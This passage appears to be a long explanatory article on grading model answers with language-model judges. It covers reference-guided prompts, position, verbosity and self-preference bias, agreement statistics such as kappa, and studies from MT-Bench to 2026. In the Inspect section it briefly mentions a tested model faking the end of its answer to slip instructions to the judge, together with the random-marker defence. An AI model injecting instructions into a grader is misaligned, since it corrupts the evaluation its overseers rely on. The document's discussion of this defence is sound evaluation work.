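# Grading answers against a reference with a strong language model: repeated scoring, seeds and reliability

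## How a language model grades an answer against a reference

In many tests, language models answer questions in their own words. When a test has thousands of questions, another language model, called the judge, often grades the answers. The judge receives the question, a reference answer (the one the test's makers treat as correct) and the candidate answer that the tested model wrote. It returns either a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a numerical score on a scale.

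The practice is widespread, but researchers often don't check it. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text, where results depend directly on knowing which answers were right. To decide this, 91% of the papers used an automatic method, most often a language-model judge (26 papers), followed by word overlap (19) and exact or near-exact matching (14). Only 14 of the 61 papers that used an automatic method had compared its decisions with human ones.

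### Why comparing strings is not enough

The older approach uses a program to compare the text of the answer with that of the reference. Exact match gives credit only if the two are identical. Word overlap is less strict. Its usual version, token F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

Suppose the reference is "Maria was born in March". The candidate "Maria was born in July" gets an F1 of 0.8 because it shares four of its five words with the reference, although the month is wrong. "March is her birth month" is correct but gets only 0.2 because it shares one word in five. Exact match gives both zero. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) includes a more extreme case from real data, a question to which "The early Polish state" and "Poland" are the same answer but have an F1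 of zero.

These failures also change how models rank. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 models on 15 tasks, told each to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, and used a text pattern to extract whatever followed. Llama-3 70B broke the format on more than 60% of the open-ended mathematics questions. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose about six. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 29 points of accuracy, often because wordy answers overlap poorly with short references.

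This is somewhat circular, since the "true" accuracy used to calculate those losses came from a language-model judge. But 11 people also labelled a sample, making 3,212 annotations, and agreed with that judge 97.5% of the time.

### One item from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a software framework for testing models, and documents a typical grading procedure in *Model Grading*. Suppose the question is "In which month was Maria born?", the reference is "Maria was born in March" and the candidate is "March is her birth month". Inspect puts the three texts into a template, each between its own opening and closing markers, and adds the grading instructions. Under the default instructions, the judge model reasons first and then ends its reply with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Here it might write that the candidate names the same month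 as the reference and then give "GRADE: C".

A search pattern then extracts the last grade in the judge's reply. It uses the last one because a candidate answer could contain the words "GRADE: C" and the judge might copy them while reasoning. Inspect also puts a random code in each marker, which it creates only after the tested model has finished writing. This prevents the tested model from faking the end of its answer and adding instructions to the judge after it.

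A correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, and the accuracy is the average over the test set. (An optional setting allows half marks.) Sometimes the pattern can't extract a grade from the judge's reply. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats the judge as part of the measuring instrument, so it leaves an item with an unreadable verdict out of the average, but it counts an unreadable answer from the tested model as wrong. With one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one unreadable verdict, the accuracy is 1 out of 2. This policy seems right, but if a judge garbles its verdicts mainly on long or strange answers, the average describes the answers that were easy to grade. Readers need the number of unscored items to notice this.

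Most of the design choices are in the judge's instructions. *FrugalRAG* (2025) has the judge copy out the final answer from the response, repeat the reference, explain whether the two are equivalent, and then answer yes or no. The prompt forbids arguing for any answer other than the reference, which keeps the judge from solving the problem again instead of comparing the answers.

Tests differ in what they count as equivalent to the reference. *Judging the Judges* (2024) marks "December" incorrect if the reference is "December 20", but accepts "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra detail is not wrong. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of facts about Nigeria with Claude Opus 5 as judge, accepts 89% for 88.9%, accepts a number without its unit, and reserves "incorrect" for empty answers, refusals and facts that are genuinely wrong or different. A judge following those rules could reasonably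 accept "December", so the same answer can pass one test and fail another without either judge making a mistake.

### Relevance, correctness and completeness

A grader can look for at least three things in an answer. Relevance is whether the answer is about the right thing, correctness is whether it agrees with the reference, and completeness is whether it covers everything the reference contains. An answer can easily have one of these qualities without another. For example, suppose the question is "When and where was Maria born?" and the reference is "In Lagos, in March 1990".

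| Candidate answer | Relevant | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Lagos. | Yes | Yes | No |
| In Lagos, in July 1990. | Yes | No | Yes |
| She studied medicine in Ibadan. | No | Nothing to compare | No |

A judge told only to "rate this answer from 1 to 10" could reasonably give a 5 to "In Lagos", which omits the date, and another 5 to "In Lagos, in July 1990", which invents one. Most users would mind the invented date far more, but neither the individual scores nor their average over a test set would show whether a model leaves things out or makes things up.

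One remedy is a richer set of verdicts. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) includes a five-way scheme that labels student answers as correct, contradictory, partially correct but incomplete, irrelevant, or outside the subject. Its two-way scheme combines the last four as "incorrect". Another remedy is to score each criterion separately and combine the scores by a stated rule. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) does this for search results, splitting relevance into exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit. Topicality was essential but not sufficient for a good final label, so a prompt that rewards an answer for seeming on topic may misgrade it.

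Separate criteria help only if the judge keeps them apart. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which judges used their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and let fluency affect their relevance scores. Human graders have a similar weakness, the halo effect, where a good impression on one point raises the marks on the others. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows the judge one criterion at a time in its main experiments. A rubric with five criteria then takes five requests per answer instead of one.

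### Why the judge is usually the stronger model

A judge with a reference only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, while a judge without one has to know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge can agree well with human graders overall and still struggle on the questions it could not answer itself. It also found that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with people better when given good references than GPT-4o did when given machine-written ones.

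The benefit of a reference is easiest to see when the answer is hard to work out. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and computed the answers from 45,441 device records. Some of the questions ask for the median of a group of devices. A judge can't find that median by reading the candidate answer, but if it is given the median, it can use simple arithmetic to check whether the candidate's number is within 5% of it. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the computed truth on 99.4% of 4,530 answers when it had the reference, and on 84.9% when it had only the question and the answer. Giving it passages from the scientific literature instead of the reference raised agreement to only 86.1%.

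In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of which human annotators had judged correct. Qwen3-32B graded 95.8% of the answers correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the twelve models compared did worse without the reference, by 5.6 to 19 points. The exception was a one-billion-parameter model that scored below 50% either way.

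Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than answering the question, but it still takes some skill. Given the reference, Llama-3.2-3B graded only 61% of the VerifyBench answers correctly, and random guessing would get 50%. It typically made mistakes such as rejecting the right set of values because they came in a different order, or rejecting an algebraic expression because the tested model had not simplified it. A grader needs to be able to do the algebra to recognize that two such expressions are equivalent.

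A weak judge may also find the tested model's errors convincing. In the solar-cell study, Qwen3-14B wrote all the candidate answers and was also one of the judges. Without references, it accepted 46% of the wrong answers and gave the top rank to the version of itself that answered from memory, whose true accuracy was 4.2%. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted even more wrong answers (58%), so this does not prove that Qwen3-14B favoured its own work. It is still a good argument against letting a model grade its own answers, which Inspect does by default if the tester names no other judge.

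How strong a judge needs to be depends on the comparison. For the short answers in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a 4-billion-parameter judge differed from a 235-billion-parameter one by 1.4% on average. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model only to compare answers with references, and on most of their tasks it performed about as well as general-purpose judges many times its size. A large judge is the safe choice when nobody has tested whether a small one is good enough.

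### Temperature and seed

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. At a temperature of zero it picks the most likely word, but its replies can still differ between runs, because small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied.

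The random picks come from a random-number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. With the same seed the generator produces the same sequence, so a second run can make the same random choices as the first.

Inspect runs the judge with the provider's default settings, which according to UK AISI often means a temperature of 1.0 and no seed, so the grades of borderline answers can change from run to run. A tester can ask for a temperature of zero, but Inspect drops that setting when an OpenAI model is reasoning, and the OpenAI interface it uses for GPT-5 and later models doesn't accept a seed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every language-model judge ran at temperature zero except OpenAI's Luna, which required 1.0.

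A repeat means grading the same candidate answer again with the same judge and prompt. A rerun means having the tested model answer again and grading the new answer. Scores differ between repeats only because of the judge's randomness, to which reruns add the randomness of the tested model.

### True quality, bias and noise

A simple equation covers most of what can go wrong with a score:

score = true quality + bias + noise

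Bias is the part of the error that stays the same each time the judge grades the same answer, while noise varies between repeats and averages out to zero. A judge is lenient if it consistently scores higher than human graders would, and severe if it consistently scores lower. Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10 and the judge is lenient by one point. Four repeats might give 8, 9, 7 and 8, with a mean of 8. After a hundred more, the mean would still be close to 8, because averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of repeats but doesn't change the bias.

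Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Drawing on the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish noise, which reduces reliability, from bias, which reduces validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but always reads two degrees too high.

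In the solar-cell study, Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 300 randomly chosen answers a second time without the reference, and 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same. Over the full set, the reference-free verdicts matched the truth only 84.9% of the time. The judge would therefore repeat most of its errors.

The usual textbook form of the equation can mislead because it has only two terms on the right, true score plus error. Stanford AIMS Lab defines the true score as the expected value of the observed score, roughly the average over endless repetition, so the "true" score of the answer above is 8, including the bias. A bias can also vary between answers. If a judge likes long answers, every repeat of a long answer scores high, and a reliability calculation treats the difference as real. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their biases differ. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads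 Confidence Selection* (2026) gives the example of correct answers that the references omit, which judges who see only the references all mark down, so the average score is just as low.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to compare two graders is to count how often they agree. That count flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

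Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at random, but gave each verdict as often as it usually does. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two graders each mark 90% of answers correct and agree on 85% of all answers. By chance, both would mark 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers correct and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 incorrect, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is so low because the graders mostly disagree about which answers are incorrect. Out of 200 answers, each grader marks 20 incorrect, but only 5 of those are the same answers, which is poor agreement if the purpose of the test is to find mistakes.

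The same correction matters for the solar-cell judges because only 20.4% of the candidate answers in that study were correct. A judge that rejected every answer would have matched the truth 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 without references matched it 84.9% of the time, only 5.3 percentage points more. Its kappa was 0.56 without references and 0.98 with them.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders or repeats. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers.

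That share depends on the answers as well as the judge. Suppose a judge's noise has a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation is 9/10 on a mixed set of answers whose quality has a variance of 9, but only 1/2 on a set of similar answers whose quality has a variance of 1. For this reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues against treating a reliability coefficient as a property of the judge. It recommends reporting how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, measured against labels known to be correct.

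Those two rates also show errors that cancel out in the overall accuracy. When Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 literature passages in place of references, its grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. It had rejected 33.2% of the correct answers, which lowered the figure by about 6.8 points, and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, which raised it by about 7.1.

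## MT-Bench: GPT-4 as judge in 2023, and 21 judges on the same data in 2026

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, did much to make language-model judges standard. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. One mathematics question asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, which is 0, and then for an x that makes the expression zero, which is 2. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check the mathematics, but there is no single correct blog post to compare an answer with, so the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge.

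"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" proposed three ways of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gets one answer and rates it from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, it also gets a reference answer, whether it is rating one answer or comparing two. Pairwise comparison detects small differences better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (6 models make 15 pairs, and 21 make 210). Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but its ratings may shift more if the judge model changes.

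A model's MT-Bench score is the average rating of its 160 answers. In 2023, with GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, scored 2.61.

The researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. With ties excluded, GPT-4 and a human grader picked the same winner 85% of the time, and two human graders did so 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The paper's abstract gives only the higher result, which excludes ties, as "over 80%".

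### The reference-guided prompt

The prompt for grading one answer against a reference begins with instructions to be impartial and to consider correctness and helpfulness. The judge must then compare the answer with the reference, identify and correct any mistakes, and be as objective as possible. It must explain its judgement before giving a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, so that a program can find the rating.

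Two conversations follow the instructions. One contains both questions with their reference answers, and the other has the same questions with the tested model's answers. The judge is to focus on the model's second answer. Zheng and colleagues first put each turn in a separate prompt, but GPT-4 then had trouble finding the earlier answer that a follow-up question referred to.

The prompt doesn't explain what a 5 means, or how many points a mistake costs. It also combines correctness and helpfulness in one number.

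Any other criteria a tester adds to the judge's prompt affect the same score. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) includes a judge prompt for Japanese that takes points off for answers in other languages and gives the lowest rating to an answer with no Japanese, unless it is only code or calculations. A correct explanation in English would get the same rating as nonsense. That's reasonable for a test of Japanese assistants, but the score no longer measures agreement with the reference.

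### Ten mathematics questions

The best-known evidence for using references in the 2023 paper comes from a very small test of ten mathematics questions, each with one answer from LLaMA-13B and one from Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on LLaMA. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, for 20 judgements in total, and the researchers counted how often it called a wrong answer correct.

| What the prompt contained | Wrong answer accepted |
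|---|---|
| Default instructions | 14 of 20 |
| Instructions to solve the problem first | 6 of 20 |
| A reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 had written the reference in a separate request, without seeing the two answers, so it contained only what GPT-4 could work out on its own.

One of the paper's examples shows why it helped anyway. A man buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The total is $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. One model answered $115 and the other answered $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct, wrote out the three subtotals without a mistake, and then added them to get $295. When given the question alone, it answered $280.

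This probably happened because a language model picks each word based on all the text before it. Here that text included another model's confident "$295" and, by the time GPT-4 reached the sum, its own statement that this answer was right. Both made 295 more likely to come next. Telling the judge to solve the problem first removes the early verdict, but the judge can still see the wrong answers, and Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. Writing the reference in a separate request avoids both problems.

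These numbers are weak evidence. Even if the 20 judgements were independent, which they aren't, 3 out of 20 would be compatible with a true error rate from about 5% to 36%. The prompts also differed in more than the reference. The default one asked about six qualities, including creativity and depth, while the other two asked about correctness and helpfulness and told the judge to look for mistakes. Some of the drop from 14 could come from these differences in wording.

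A reference the judge writes itself should help only when the judge can solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on 1,036 answers to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions. The table shows GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators.

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
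| Questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, its own reference answer barely changed the agreement, while a human-written one tripled it. A good judge matters most on these questions because they tend to be hard.

A much larger comparison with a newer judge had a similar result. In the solar-cell study, Han and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of wrong answers without a reference and 0.1% with one. It rejected a larger share of right answers, 30.7% without a reference and 2.3% with one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes giving too much credit to wrong answers as the typical fault of judges without references. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 did accept more wrong answers (about 400) than it rejected right ones (about 280), but only because about four in five of the answers were wrong.

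The judge was most lenient with a system that answered by querying a database. Without references, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that only retrieved text. With references, it accepted 0.8%. The judge could not work out these statistics itself, unlike the price of the books.

References change grades outside mathematics too. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to 105,000 varied tasks with and without a reference, and its scores differed for most of them. They then trained smaller models on these grades. The models did poorly when they were trained without references and then given one, or trained with references and then given none. Leaving the reference out of a random share of the training examples reduced the problem. Before giving references to a specially trained judge, a tester should therefore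 check whether its training examples included them.

### Where a reference does harm

Many of MT-Bench's reference answers, which GPT-4 wrote, were wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning references and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gives an area of 0 for a triangle whose area is 3. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the startup Inflection AI had found wrong reference solutions in nearly 25% of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples.

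A correct reference can also do harm if it is only one of many acceptable answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. When the judge had the reference but not the article, it did no better than when it saw only the summary it was checking.

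One plausible reason is that two good summaries of the same article pick different details, and a judge comparing them counts the differences as errors. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. MT-Bench's design fits this result fairly well, since it uses references by default for mathematics and reasoning but not for travel blogs.

### Three biases, as measured in 2023

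Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, for 23.8%.

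Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, partly because of its label. When the researchers renamed "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", its consistency rose to 56.2%. The test was hard, because even a person might struggle to choose between two nearly identical answers. The paper's remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, which doubles the cost. Adding three sample judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each request four times as expensive. The researchers were also unsure whether the samples would introduce new biases.

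Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded items in front of the original ones, so a five-item list became a ten-item list with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

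Self-preference, which the paper calls self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. The researchers compared each model's win rate under each judge with its win rate under human graders. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

However, the judges also favoured some models other than themselves, the differences were small, and there wasn't much data. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether self-preference existed. A proper experiment would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that. Later papers often cite the 10% and 25% figures as if they proved self-preference.

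### The same biases with one answer and a reference

In the 2023 tests, the judge always compared two answers. A judge that grades a single answer against a reference can't favour one answer over another because of its position. For this reason, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluated a dental-hygiene coach, scored each response in its own prompt.

Order can still matter if the judge grades several answers in a row. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers in batches of up to 25. Han and colleagues compared verdicts from agents that graded one batch with verdicts from agents that graded several, and they matched on 96% of 1,508 answers. Repeating the grading without references gave similar agreement, 97.3%, so working through several batches had a small effect at most.

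*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single answers without references and found that the ratings bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when the judge has neither a second answer nor a reference to compare them with.

When a judge grades a single answer, verbosity bias would mean a higher rating for padding, or a lenient verdict on a long answer that contains the right fact along with some wrong ones. Restricting the verdict to "correct" or "incorrect" limits this bias more than using a rating that also covers helpfulness. The instructions also need a rule about extra material, like the one in *Judging the Judges* that accepts additions unless they are false.

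When a judge assigns scores, self-preference means that it scores its own answers higher. References seem to reduce this bias. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had references, even when a judge graded its own output, and Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written references reduced it.

If the judge's own model wrote the reference, as in MT-Bench, a less obvious form of self-preference can remain. A tested model from the same family may make the same mistake as the reference and get full marks for it. Regrading the answers with a judge from another family is a useful check but may not remove the bias completely. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work linking self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and one model's writing can be familiar to another.

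### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges against MT-Bench's human votes. The judges came from nine providers and were released between April 2024 and March 2026. They were tested on 2,391 of MT-Bench's pairwise comparisons, as well as on JudgeBench (350 pairs), whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench (2,981 pairs), whose labels record which answer people chose. The study collected about 541,000 judgements in total.

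All the judges ran at temperature zero with the same pairwise prompt. The researchers mostly switched off or limited extended reasoning in models that had it. The study therefore can't show how a reference answer or more reasoning would have changed the judgments, and some of these models would probably have judged better in normal use.

The table gives the MT-Bench results for six of the judges. Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the judge matched the human verdict, excluding those the human called a tie. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer in position A is from one half, so a judge with no preference for either position gets 0 and one that always picks the same position gets 0.5. The "flipped" column shows how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha over three to five repeats.

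| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Position bias | Flipped | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

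Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Smaller and cheaper models mostly had more of it, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) had more than the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini (0.047). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were near opposite ends of the list, despite being from the same family.

A judge with low position bias can still change many verdicts when the order of the answers changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of the pairs, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B. Some of those changes are probably noise, since MiniMax M2.7 also had the lowest repeatability in the study.

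Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias by calculating the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge, which is practically zero. They conclude that the problem has shrunk a great deal since 2023 but warn against assuming the same for other prompts.

That may well be right, but this test is weaker than the one with the reworded lists. The two answers in the 2023 test had the same content and differed only in padding, while those in the 2026 test came from different models and differed in quality as well as length. If the longer answers were slightly worse, a judge biased toward padding could still show no correlation. Repeating the 2023 experiment on current judges would settle the question at little expense.

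### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

On the MT-Bench comparisons, the 21 judges agreed with the human graders 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the 34-to-41-point gap to chance agreement. They warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the human grader called a tie. The kappa apparently keeps them, because the paper puts chance agreement at about 1/3, the value for three equally common labels (A, B and tie). With chance agreement at 1/3, the formula for kappa can be turned round to find the observed agreement:

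observed agreement = 1/3 + 0.48 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.65

So the judge agreed with the human graders on about 65% of all the comparisons. The kappa of 0.48 is 37 points below the 85% agreement rate, which leaves out ties. Including the ties accounts for roughly 20 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. A judge that agreed on 85% of the comparisons with ties included would have a kappa of about 0.78.

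The 2023 results and RewardBench both support this reading. GPT-4's agreement with human graders fell from 85% to 66% when Zheng and colleagues counted ties, almost the same drop. On RewardBench, which has only two labels, Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement of 94.3% and a kappa of 0.879. If the two labels were equally common, chance correction alone would turn 94.3% agreement into a kappa of 0.886.

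Norman and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that balanced labels raise chance agreement. Chance agreement is highest when one label dominates, as when two graders both mark 90% of answers correct.

The kappa of 0.48 is still valid, and it shows that judges and people often disagree about whether two answers are equally good. But people disagree with each other about this just as much. The human graders of 2023 agreed on 63% of votes with ties included, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 with chance at 1/3, so on this data a judge at 0.48 agrees with a person about as well as another person does. Norman and colleagues are right that evaluators should report kappa, but evaluators should calculate it on the same comparisons as the agreement figure beside it.

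### Judges that repeat themselves and are still biased

The two judges with the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B (0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988), also had the strongest position bias. Such a judge nearly always gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers in the same order, partly because it nearly always favours the same position. Swapping the answers reveals this bias, but repeating the question in the same order doesn't.

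Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. The result is expected, because repeatability only compares a judge with itself. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a repeatability above 0.95 but almost no position bias, so high repeatability doesn't imply bias either. The researchers recommend measuring both and accepting a repeatability above 0.95 as evidence of a reliable judge only if position bias is below 0.10.

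On average, the judges flipped more of their verdicts on harder material, 17.3% on JudgeBench compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder pairs, about 2% of the time.

### How far a judge's rank can move

The ranking of the judges depends heavily on the data. Llama 3.3 70B shifts the most between benchmarks, falling 15 places from 5th out of 21 on MT-Bench (kappa 0.465) to 20th on JudgeBench (0.283), where only Mixtral 8x22B ranks lower. The main text of *Reliability without Validity* also gives 15, but the abstract gives 14. The abstract's figure may come from an earlier draft with 20 judges, since the text still mentions that number in one place.

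The shift is less dramatic than it sounds, because MT-Bench hardly separates these judges. The best and worst differ by only 0.135 in kappa, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's fifth place on MT-Bench meant little, since it was 0.046 behind the leader there and 0.592 behind on JudgeBench.

The same is true of OpenAI's models. Two years of development barely changed their MT-Bench scores, which were 0.451 for GPT-4o, 0.451 for GPT-4.1 and 0.457 for GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench they scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. MT-Bench's labels record which answer a person preferred, and people disagree about that too much for the scores to distinguish better judges. JudgeBench is more relevant to grading against a reference because its labels concern correctness.

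### Grading human mathematics

In all these tests, language models had written the answers. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested judges on 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Each judge received the problem, the reference solution with a step-by-step marking scheme, and the student's work, and had to reason before giving a mark.

The judges still did badly. The table shows how often each judge matched the expert's mark exactly and how often it was off by two points or more. It covers the students' answers and 224 answers to the same problems that language models wrote while playing a student.

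| Judge | Students: exact | Students: off by 2+ | Models: exact | Models: off by 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the marks matched the first expert's exactly and none differed by two points, so the marking scheme was evidently clear enough for people to apply.

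The researchers also looked at the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, it misjudged how serious an error was, often giving partial credit after a miscalculation where the scheme allowed none. In another 20, it disagreed with the expert about logical rigour and was usually too lenient about gaps in the argument. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual notation. A reference solution gives the judge a correct argument to compare against, but the judge still has to decide how much credit a different and partly wrong argument deserves.

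Better prompts did not help much. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to verify its work before giving a mark raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. A vote among several model agents slightly raised the share of exact marks, to 38.8%, but also raised the share of large errors, to 31.2%. After 72 badly graded answers were rewritten in a tidier style, the grades for 89% of them were still off by two points or more.

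Mao and colleagues conclude that students make less predictable mistakes than language models do, and that judges are used to the mistakes of models. That is plausible, but only the students' answers had gone through handwriting recognition and conversion into English. The researchers removed answers with obvious transcription problems, but subtler problems could explain part of the difference.

Requiring a judge to match human marks exactly is also a strict standard. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) instead measured how well judges ranked students' answers. With the correct solution in the prompt, Claude's marks for structured physics problems had a rank correlation of 0.885 with the human marks, where 1 means the same order. A teacher could use such a judge to identify which students need help, even if many of its marks were a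 point or two off.

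## The Ragas accuracy score and a comparison of 54 judges with human graders

A judge can rank answers correctly and still give most of them the wrong mark. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA examined this difference by comparing 54 judges. All 54 used Answer Accuracy, a reference-based metric from Ragas, an open-source library for testing systems that look up documents before they answer a question.

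### How Answer Accuracy works

As Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* explains, the judge compares the candidate with the reference twice, in two separate prompts with different wording. Each time it returns 4 for an exact match, 2 for a partial match, or 0 if the candidate is wrong or answers a different question. A program divides each rating by 4 and takes the average:

Answer Accuracy = (first rating / 4 + second rating / 4) / 2

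If only one of the two ratings is readable, Ragas uses that one.

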